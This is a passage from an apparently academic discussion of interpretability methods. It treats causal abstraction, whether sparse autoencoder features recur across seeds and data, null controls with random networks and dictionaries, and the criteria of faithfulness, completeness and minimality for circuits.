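Another response is to accept a permissive notion of implementation but set a stricter standard for explanation. Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation in Woodward's sense. They warn that lax constraints on mappings may admit too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that the problem is best approached through generalisation and prediction. A network might then implement every algorithm for its task in some minimal sense, while few of those algorithms help to explain it, because few have a mapping that still holds on new inputs.

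The experiment with unfamiliar names supports this view. If researchers have to retrain the map for new names, it only records exchanges they have already seen, and the algorithm attached to it predicts nothing.

Parasite features are a harder case because they carry over to new inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map so that the topic, entertainment or food, would control the answer in place of the adjectives. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all absent from the map's training data, exchanges between topics made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. Requiring a map to work on new words would therefore rule out the map for indirect objects but allow this one.

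### Restrictions with a reason of their own

A restriction whose only justification is that the test would otherwise be trivial is as arbitrary as the rule that every dictionary must have 4,096 atoms. So far, limits on a map's complexity have no other justification. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the variable. They tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and counting the bits needed to describe it, but never agreed on how complex a probe may be. It is easier to justify reporting how complex a map must be before it succeeds, and comparing that with the complexity needed for an untrained network, because the comparison depends on what training did and needs no fixed limit.

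The way layers read activations gives an independent reason for linearity, because the next layer can more easily use a variable that is stored linearly. This supports less than researchers often want, because it does not show that the network uses every variable that a linear map can connect to its output, or rule out that some variables are stored in other ways.

An explanation has to match the network's ordinary behaviour, because that behaviour is what it is meant to explain. This requirement excludes the mappings that score perfectly on untrained models, and it excludes gender agreement, because without intervention the model outputs "the woman is". An explanation also has to succeed on new inputs, because a claim that a network uses a variable covers inputs beyond those in the training set. For the same reason, a dictionary has to reconstruct activations it has not stored.

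Neither requirement excludes the false carries. Excluding them requires a condition on the interventions themselves, that exchanging a variable should change an activation only in ways that a change in that variable normally would. In the small example, the activations for a man and a woman differ by (6, 0). Adding (6, 0) to the man's activation gives (3, −1), and the verb stays singular. The condition is needed because the test is meant to find out what the variable does in the network as it normally runs. The result also depends on the network, because if training had made n vary with gender, the same exchange could have changed the verb. The condition is hard to apply to addition because two sums that differ in whether they carry must also differ in their digits. Comparing averages over many sums removes only part of that problem.

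A further restriction follows from what it means to intervene on a part. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether its first two inputs are equal, whether its last two are equal, and whether those answers agree. Another circuit computes the first equality and then the final answer directly. An invertible map turns one circuit into the other, since the first equality and the final answer determine the second equality. But setting "the last two are equal" to true in the first circuit corresponds, in the second, to adding a rule that the final answer copies the first equality, not to setting a part to a fixed value.

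In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) determine which re-descriptions of a network's variables preserve causal abstractions. They start with the variables divided into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables. Invertible changes within blocks, followed by a reordering of the entries, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

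This result assumes the blocks are given, so a researcher cannot use it to choose which parts to start with. It does help separate differences of notation from real disagreements. If the two neurons of the small layer form a single block, the neuron pair, the diagonal pair and the pair at 20 degrees are three ways of writing the same part. If each neuron is its own block, both rotations mix the blocks, and setting one diagonal coefficient to a fixed value is no longer the same as setting one neuron. A pluralist who accepts the neurons and the diagonals as separate parts then accepts two different causal models of the layer and needs evidence for each.

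## Stability across seeds, data and analysis choices

To test whether a direction is one of a network's parts, a researcher can repeat the analysis with a different random seed, different data or different settings and see whether the direction appears again. Many researchers take recurrence as evidence that the direction belongs to the network rather than to one run of the method. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the runs had in common.

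### Why recurrence counts as evidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt set out the general argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). Something is robust, in his sense, if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Any one method can produce an artefact, but methods that work differently are unlikely to produce the same one, because they should go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods has a one in ten chance of reporting a particular part that is not there. If their errors are independent, all three will report it one time in a thousand. If their errors have a common source, all three may report it one time in ten, in which case the second and third methods add no evidence.

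Wimsatt also described a case in which models only seemed to be independent. Biologists had built a series of mathematical models which all implied that natural selection between groups is weak. But the models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Comparing SAEs across seeds carries a similar risk. Researchers usually change only the random initial weights and keep the activations, their order and the training objective the same. If an atom recurs, the initial weights are probably not responsible for it, but the objective still may be. For example, an L1 penalty encourages feature absorption whatever the initial weights are, so an atom for "short" that also carries "starts with S" might recur in every run.

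### Two ways to compare dictionaries

The atoms of a dictionary have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their atoms first. One-to-one matching gives each atom its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of their cosine similarities. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The mean best match is simpler. It averages, over the atoms in the first dictionary, each atom's highest cosine similarity with any atom in the second, so several atoms may share a partner.

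Let the first dictionary be the three atoms from the two-neuron layer, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and let the second have atoms at 0, 60 and 150 degrees. The cosine similarities are:

| | 0° | 60° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| **45°** | 0.71 | 0.97 | −0.26 |
| **90°** | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The best matches for the first dictionary's atoms are 1.00, 0.97 and 0.87, with a mean of 0.94. The atoms at 45 and 90 degrees have the same best match, the second dictionary's atom at 60 degrees. One-to-one matching pairs that atom with the one at 45 degrees, so the match for the atom at 90 degrees falls to 0.50 and the mean to 0.82.

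Many studies then count two atoms as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7. By that rule, all three atoms of the first dictionary recur under best matching, but only two under one-to-one matching. The two methods differ less in large dictionaries, where one-to-one matching pairs most atoms with their nearest neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean best match, the share of atoms above 0.7, and a stricter share that also accounts for the encoder.

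The threshold of 0.7 is lenient for this dispute. The neuron direction (1, 0) and the diagonal (1/√2, 1/√2) have a cosine of 0.707, so they count as one feature under this rule, even though the difference between them is what pluralists and monists disagree about. In a space of several hundred dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines near zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is strong evidence that two atoms are related but much weaker evidence that they are the same.

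### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Besides its decoder direction, each atom has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation. Paulo and Belrose counted an atom as shared if both directions were matched to the same atom in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of them. SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The shared fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose added atoms or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training.

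Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The unshared atoms could all be real, with each SAE missing some features, but the features can't all be equally likely to be missed. If every SAE found a random half of a network's features, any two would share only half their atoms without either being wrong. But after eight more runs, only (1/2)⁸ of the first SAE's atoms, or 0.4 per cent, would still lack a counterpart. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of atoms appeared in only one, so atoms must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

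Unshared atoms can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatically generated explanation predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), but its similarity to the atom paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of SAEs, and that it is easier to achieve than these figures suggest. Their best TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a mean one-to-one cosine of 0.80. This is consistent with the 42 per cent figure, because a mean can be high while many atoms fall below a threshold, and because Song and colleagues had selected the settings that gave the most agreement. Agreement was highest for common features, with a mean cosine of 0.96 for the few most frequent atoms and 0.51 for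 the rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their explanations at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that different numbers of dead atoms (atoms that never activate) may explain part of the conflict.

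Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability atom by atom. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2, and recorded how often each atom of one SAE had a counterpart in the others. They called an atom stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of them and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. Most atoms lay near one end or the other. They also compared types of SAE on the same layer:

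| Type of SAE | Active atoms | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These figures are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding about L1, but the more stable SAE reconstructs the activations less well. Better reconstruction also went with less stability within the TopK family. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

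### Different dictionary sizes and amounts of data

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving atoms from a larger one into a smaller one. An atom that improved the reconstruction had supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there and could only serve as a replacement. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 atoms, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's errors were unusually large wherever that atom was active.

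A monist can accept such additions, because a short list of parts can be incomplete without being wrong. The compound atoms in larger dictionaries are more of a problem. One of them, for Albert Einstein, split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Whether a researcher sees Einstein as one part or several may therefore depend on the number of atoms the researcher chose.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of a BatchTopK SAE's features strictly matched those of the full-data SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. One of their causal tests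 ablates the features associated with one class of text and checks that other classes are unaffected. Scores on this test barely changed with the amount of data, so dictionaries with few features in common can do about equally well under intervention.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training finds the best dictionary and all the best dictionaries contain the same features. In sparse coding, the second condition is guaranteed only under strict assumptions. If it fails, the two dictionaries may still differ however much data is added.

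### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

In the two-neuron layer, suppose one run yields the neurons, another the diagonals and a third the pair at 20 degrees. No direction appears in all three runs, but all three pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that something similar explains much of the instability in real SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues first asked how much the unstable atoms matter. These atoms were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and they responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. To compensate for this lower activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Even so, removing the stable atoms did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions.

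They then found the main directions along which one SAE's unstable atoms vary. These directions accounted for another SAE's unstable atoms almost as well as for the atoms they came from. A simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable atoms by their direction also worked about equally well on the other SAEs. The region that unstable atoms occupy therefore recurs across SAEs, even though the individual atoms do not.

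Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 in general position and 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a typical feature from the plane had a counterpart in only about a quarter of runs. The learned atoms still overlapped more between runs than random subspaces would.

The subspace in GPT-2 is far less specific than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable atoms spread over 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Any subspace of that size captures about 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction, so a fair amount of overlap would occur by chance. The classifier is better evidence that the region is distinctive. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the rotation of atoms within a subspace as one cause of instability and do not claim that it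 explains every unstable feature.

They also ran the most important null control for stability, using a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stability disappeared, although automatic explanations of the atoms still scored well. Recurrence across seeds therefore depends on what training did to the network, whereas high explanation scores need not.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of this instability can be predicted from a single SAE. A classifier given six statistics for each atom ranked a random stable atom above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time. Ranking by activation frequency alone was right 61 per cent of the time, so rarity explains only part of the instability, at least among atoms common enough to measure. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between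 an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded atoms were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for rotation.

The matched atoms were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations close to zero. This counts against the explanation that atoms match because a crowded region always contains one close enough to pass the threshold. It also counts against treating stable atoms as arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. The check covered only stable atoms, so it doesn't test the account of unstable ones.

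### Training for stability

Some of the freedom that lets training runs diverge is unnecessary, and removing it can make their results more similar. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) observe in *Aligned Training* that an atom's encoder and decoder directions can become almost perpendicular, and that such atoms tend to be uninterpretable. They constrain each atom's two directions to have an inner product of 1. On Gemma-2-2B, this made SAEs with different seeds more alike throughout training, and in most comparisons it also improved reconstruction.

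Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from many SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and used them as the starting point for a brief round of training. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. The extra training made some atoms less stable, which suggests that reconstruction benefits from a few directions that seldom recur.

A constraint can also produce agreement by making every run start from the same decomposition. Archetypal SAEs build each atom as a weighted average of fixed points taken from the data, and their inventors reported that this made the dictionaries more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* traces the gain to initialization, because the fixed points come from a clustering procedure that gives the same result every time, so two runs began with identical dictionaries.

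Brzozowski and Chung separated the two possible causes on Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Distance here is one minus the mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

| Type of SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same starting point, an ordinary SAE was more stable than an archetypal one. When archetypal SAEs started from different random weights, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs, it fell to 0.17 over the same number of tokens. The experiments were small, using one layer of Pythia and images of rabbits, but they are enough to undermine the original comparison.

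They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that began far apart move together. Only stabilisation shows that the data constrain the result. They also found an error in the measurement. If activations lie far from zero, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated ones look alike. The average cosine between different centres on Pythia was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero.

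### Matching directions and matching effects

Two atoms can point the same way and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched atoms do. Li trained five SAEs on a layer of an image model, removed an atom's contribution, separately removed that of its match in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if

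(squared distance between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change) ≤ 0.25.

Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12 to 70 per cent of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the test is demanding. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might have raised the lower figures.

Li found that one can predict almost all of these outcomes without running the later layers, by computing the same ratio for what the two atoms add to the layer itself. That ratio equals

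1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms' directions, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across inputs, and r is the size of the second atom's coefficients relative to the first's. For given c and ρ the smallest possible value is 1 − c²ρ², so the ratio can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with c = 0.7, which most seed studies would count as one feature, has a ratio of at least 0.51 even if the two atoms are active on exactly the same inputs. The usual figures for shared features therefore overstate how many have interchangeable effects, at least by Li's standard.

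The opposite pattern, in which different atoms have the same causal effect, would support pluralism better. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report something close to it in networks that solve equations from physics. The mean cosine between matched atoms from different SAEs was 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the roughly 0.27 expected from the best of 512 random directions in their 128-dimensional layer. They also ablated atoms and measured the smallest share of space and time that contained 80 per cent of the effect. They describe this share as stable although the atoms are not.

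Their data don't establish this. They compared the shares across separately trained networks, whereas the unstable atoms came from different SAEs trained on the same network. The standard deviations in their table run from 0.11 to 0.33, though they describe most of them as below 0.05. The measure also records how concentrated an effect is but not where it occurs, so two atoms that each affect a tenth of the domain, at opposite ends, could get the same score.

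### Different analysts

Changing only the seed is a mild test, because real analysts also differ in their methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same software would give the same account of how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. This matters legally because EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the seed, using only options from published software. Mahale then applied a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most and how large the circuit is.

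Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that many components are involved, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28 per cent) was that a few are, mainly in late layers. The evaluation metric made the most difference, and fixing it lowered the disagreement to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the seed, which here selected the test prompts, lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

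Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, analysts disagreed about the layers 27.1 per cent of the time. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2 per cent, so the search did better than chance, but not by enough to make its conclusions reliable.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement between good explanations. A third of the statements came from circuits of only ten connections, and circuit accuracy rose with size from 51 per cent, about the level of guessing, to 95 per cent. A pluralist would reject the worst circuits for poor fidelity before asking whether they agreed. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is uninformative. The study also covers only one task in one small model.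 Still, it shows that a result can hold across any number of new seeds and yet depend on the choice of metric.

### Stable but arbitrary, used but unstable

Perfect stability is easy to achieve. An analyst who always takes the neurons as the parts, or always uses the pair at 20 degrees, gets the same parts every time, whether or not training has taught the network anything. Agreement is informative only if the method could have given different answers, which is why the random starting weights matter.

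Runs from different starting points may converge on the same result even if the network does not use it. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It normally gives the same directions on every run because the activations and the objective are enough to determine them. These directions do depend on the network, but the later layers may respond to quite different ones.

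A feature's instability across training runs is poor evidence that it is unreal. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on artificial data built from 80 known features. The atoms matched the true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched one another across runs with a mean of only 0.77. The disagreement came from the surplus atoms, since several could represent the same feature almost equally well and the selection varied between runs.

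Rare features may be unstable simply because errors in representing them add little to an SAE's average loss. Unstable atoms have been found to contribute little on average, but a particular one could still matter, since a feature that is active on one token in a million may completely determine what the model does with that token.

### Feature, subspace or location

In a typical TopK SAE on GPT-2, roughly half the atoms recur across seeds as individual features, or at least as fairly close directions. For many of the rest, what recurs may be a subspace, which different seeds divide into different directions. If the network uses that subspace as a single block, the different sets of atoms are notations for the same part, and pluralists and monists have nothing to disagree about. If later layers respond to particular directions within the subspace, some seeds have produced the wrong atoms,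 and counting how often the subspace recurs will not show which seeds those are.

Interventions could distinguish these cases. Researchers could first remove the whole subspace as each of two SAEs describes it, and compare the changes in output, as Li did for single atoms. They could then change the activations by equal amounts along different directions within the subspace. If the output responds in the same orderly way in every direction, there is reason to count only the subspace as a part. If it responds in an orderly way along some directions and only with a mixture of those responses along others, there is reason to count the directions with orderly responses as parts too, even if SAEs rarely find them.

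The evidence for a stable causal location is weaker. Patil and colleagues mapped where in space and time the output changes when they ablate an atom. For one equation, ablating an atom that tracks a moving wave changed the output along the wave's path. But the atoms for these maps came from a single SAE per network, so the maps do not show whether the location would be the same with a different SAE. In Mahale's study, the attribution to early or late layers often changed with the analyst's choices.

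## Applying the criteria together

A pluralist may hope that criteria which are weak individually are strong together. For example, a lookup table is as sparse as a dictionary can be but would fail a stability test, while always taking the neurons as the parts gives perfectly stable results but would fail a sparsity test. Combining the criteria only works if the same decomposition passes every test and random decompositions do clearly worse.

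### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment found SAEs that reconstruct well but miss most known features, also tested how much the usual scores on real language models depend on what an SAE learns. They trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near random values:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms are random directions that never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
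- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms start at random and can move, but training pulls back any atom whose cosine similarity with its starting direction falls below 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions, which determine what each atom responds to, stay random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the atoms.

The SAEs covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms, and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 atoms.

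The comparison used three tests besides explained variance. For interpretability, a language model described an atom based on the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to guess which of 100 other texts activated it. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing found the atom that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately a classifier could detect the concept from that atom alone. Causal editing copied selected coefficients from one word to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The editing score averaged how well the edit made the intended change and how well it preserved everything else.

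These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active atoms, averaged over three seeds:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

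The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. About 30 per cent of atoms scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder.

### What a near-tie means

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their headline figures come from different baselines, the best one for each measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches trained SAEs on probing with one atom but is far behind on reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches them on editing but is well behind on probing with five atoms. No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure, so requiring one dictionary to do well on everything is more demanding than the headline comparison suggests.

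Across all three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one atom, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Some of the ties also occurred because the editing test had little room to show a difference. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves everything but doesn't make the intended change. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones, so the editing scores on those layers are very little evidence about any of the dictionaries. One frozen baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

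The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A frozen-decoder SAE for Gemma still trains an encoder with about 170 million weights. A soft-frozen atom can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, that starting direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given feature of the network. The atom can still reach a cosine of up to about 0.6 with the feature, whereas a random direction typically has about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine between the atom and its starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

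The near-ties therefore show that a dictionary can score well without having the right directions, but not that trained SAEs have the wrong ones. Comparisons between seeds suggest that training does more than these scores measure. If atoms in two soft-frozen SAEs started from different random directions and moved as far as they could towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.36. Yet 30 to 42 per cent of the atoms in ordinary SAEs on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-160M matched an atom from another run with a cosine of at least 0.7, so they must have moved further than the soft-frozen limit allows. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

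### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so a token never had the same vector twice.

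On reconstruction and interpretability, the random networks were much closer to the trained ones than to the noise control. In the largest model, the interpretability results for trained and random networks overlapped.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the embeddings are sparse sums of features, x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse code z and a new dictionary, WD. A random layer can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

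The entropy of each atom's activity across different tokens does separate trained networks from random ones. This entropy is zero if the atom responds to only one token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The atoms for random networks mostly detected particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe and so gives them high interpretability scores.

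These SAEs may not have made a mistake, since a random network does pass on information about tokens and the atoms may describe that information correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. Even so, a high score would not show that the network had learned a computation. Other evidence suggests that the problem is less severe in some settings. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare, so sparse methods can find something even in an untrained network.

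### Null controls as a criterion

These experiments support the further criterion that a score counts in favour of a decomposition only if suitable random or untrained cases score clearly worse. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of that score any decomposition would get.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B null cases and calculates

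p = (1 + number of null cases that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 null cases, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applies the test to probes for sentiment in BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The test measures what training added, so layers that fail it can still contain the information, much of which is already in the token embeddings and survives random processing.

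An untrained network helps to show whether a score depends on what the network learned, while a random dictionary helps to show whether it depends on the atoms. Some comparisons can't show either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the possible nulls, and these are useful for testing claims about neurons. But an SAE can rotate its atoms and encoder along with the activations, which leaves every coefficient and the reconstruction error unchanged, so it would tie with its rotated copy however good its atoms were. Untrained networks have a similar limitation as nulls for behavioural fidelity. Heap and colleagues point out that these networks predict so poorly to begin with that replacing an activation with its reconstruction can hardly make their predictions worse.

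"Clearly worse" should also depend on the size of the gap, because explained variance differs so little between seeds that even a trivial gap could be statistically significant.

### Seven candidates

The next table applies all five criteria to seven decompositions. M means someone has measured the result in at least some networks, and D means it follows from the definition or a short calculation. The last column shows whether the decomposition's good scores get clearly worse in a suitable null case.

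| Candidate | Fidelity | Sparsity | Intervention success | Stability | Null control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Exact (D) | Poor in dense layers (D) | Usually lowest of the maps tested (M) | Perfect (D) | Fails (D) |
| Random rotation of the neurons | Exact (D) | Poor (D) | Unknown | Fails if redrawn (D) | Fails (D) |
| One atom per stored activation | Exact on stored data (D) | One active atom (D) | Can't isolate a change (D) | Only with the same data (D) | Fails (D) |
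| Frozen-decoder SAE | 0.57 (M) | 160 active, as set (D) | 0.55 (M) | Near zero (D) | Unknown |
| Two trained SAEs, different seeds | 0.85 (M) | 160 active, as set (D) | 0.72 (M) | Partial (M) | Mixed (M) |
| Free non-linear map, untrained network | Exact (D) | Unknown | Over 80% to near 100% (M) | Unknown | Fails (M) |
| Parasite feature for carrying | Exact (D) | Unknown | High (M) | Unknown | Fails (M) |

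With one atom per stored activation, the only possible exchange replaces the whole activation. Copying Tokyo's atom to Paris would move Paris to Japan and also change its language, so it would succeed on one half of the editing test and fail on the other, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder fails on stability because new random directions rarely resemble the old ones. If the directions are evenly distributed, an atom's best match among 73,728 others in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.1.

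The non-linear map fails because Sutter and colleagues also obtained high scores with it on an untrained network, which is the null case. The parasite feature needs a different control. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane in which they had apparently found a carry variable, Llama's accuracy at addition fell by only 0.3 points. That is slightly more than it fell with a typical random plane, and the ten random planes they tried are too few to dismiss the difference, since p can't fall below 1/11. The size of the drop is more informative. With random digits, 45 per cent of additions carry a one from the units column, so a model that depended on this plane for carrying should have lost far more accuracy.

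Reconstruction fidelity alone ranks the candidates almost backwards. It places the trained SAEs below the random rotation, the lookup table, the map on an untrained network and the parasite feature, all of which reconstruct exactly. The criteria work much better together. The rotation fails on sparsity, the lookup table on new data and isolated edits, the frozen decoder on stability, and the untrained-network map and the parasite feature on null controls. Only the two trained SAEs avoid outright failure, and they are also the pair a pluralist would most like to accept.

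Even so, SAEs only partly meet the criteria. They beat the frozen baselines on explained variance but not always on editing, and untrained networks match them on interpretability. Their atoms recur only partly across seeds, though this recurrence depends on training, since it nearly disappeared when researchers gave GPT-2 random weights. A strict stability threshold would exclude both SAEs, while a lenient one would admit both, including the atoms they don't share. The conclusion about neurons is also less certain than it appears in the table. If later layers responded separately to each neuron in a layer, intervention tests could support a decomposition into those neurons despite their poor sparsity.

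### When the criteria conflict

Adding criteria helps only if something can satisfy them all. Researchers commonly require a circuit to meet three criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe using F(C), the performance of circuit C, and F(M), the performance of the full model.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: removing the same components K from the circuit and from the model leaves them with similar performance, for every K in the circuit.
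- Minimality: every component makes a difference to the circuit, possibly after the removal of some others.

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are in tension, and there may be no circuit that satisfies all three. The definition of minimality matters a great deal, as in a system where A and B each copy the input and the output is A OR B. The circuit {A} is faithful but incomplete, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full system still has B.

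| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal, removing one node alone | Minimal, removing the other node first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {B} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {A, B} | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If minimality means that removing any single node must do damage, no circuit passes all three tests. If the test may remove the backup first, {A, B} passes all three. The second definition seems better for finding out how the system works, since a backup is a real part of it. Someone who wants the smallest circuit that does the job has a reason to prefer the first.

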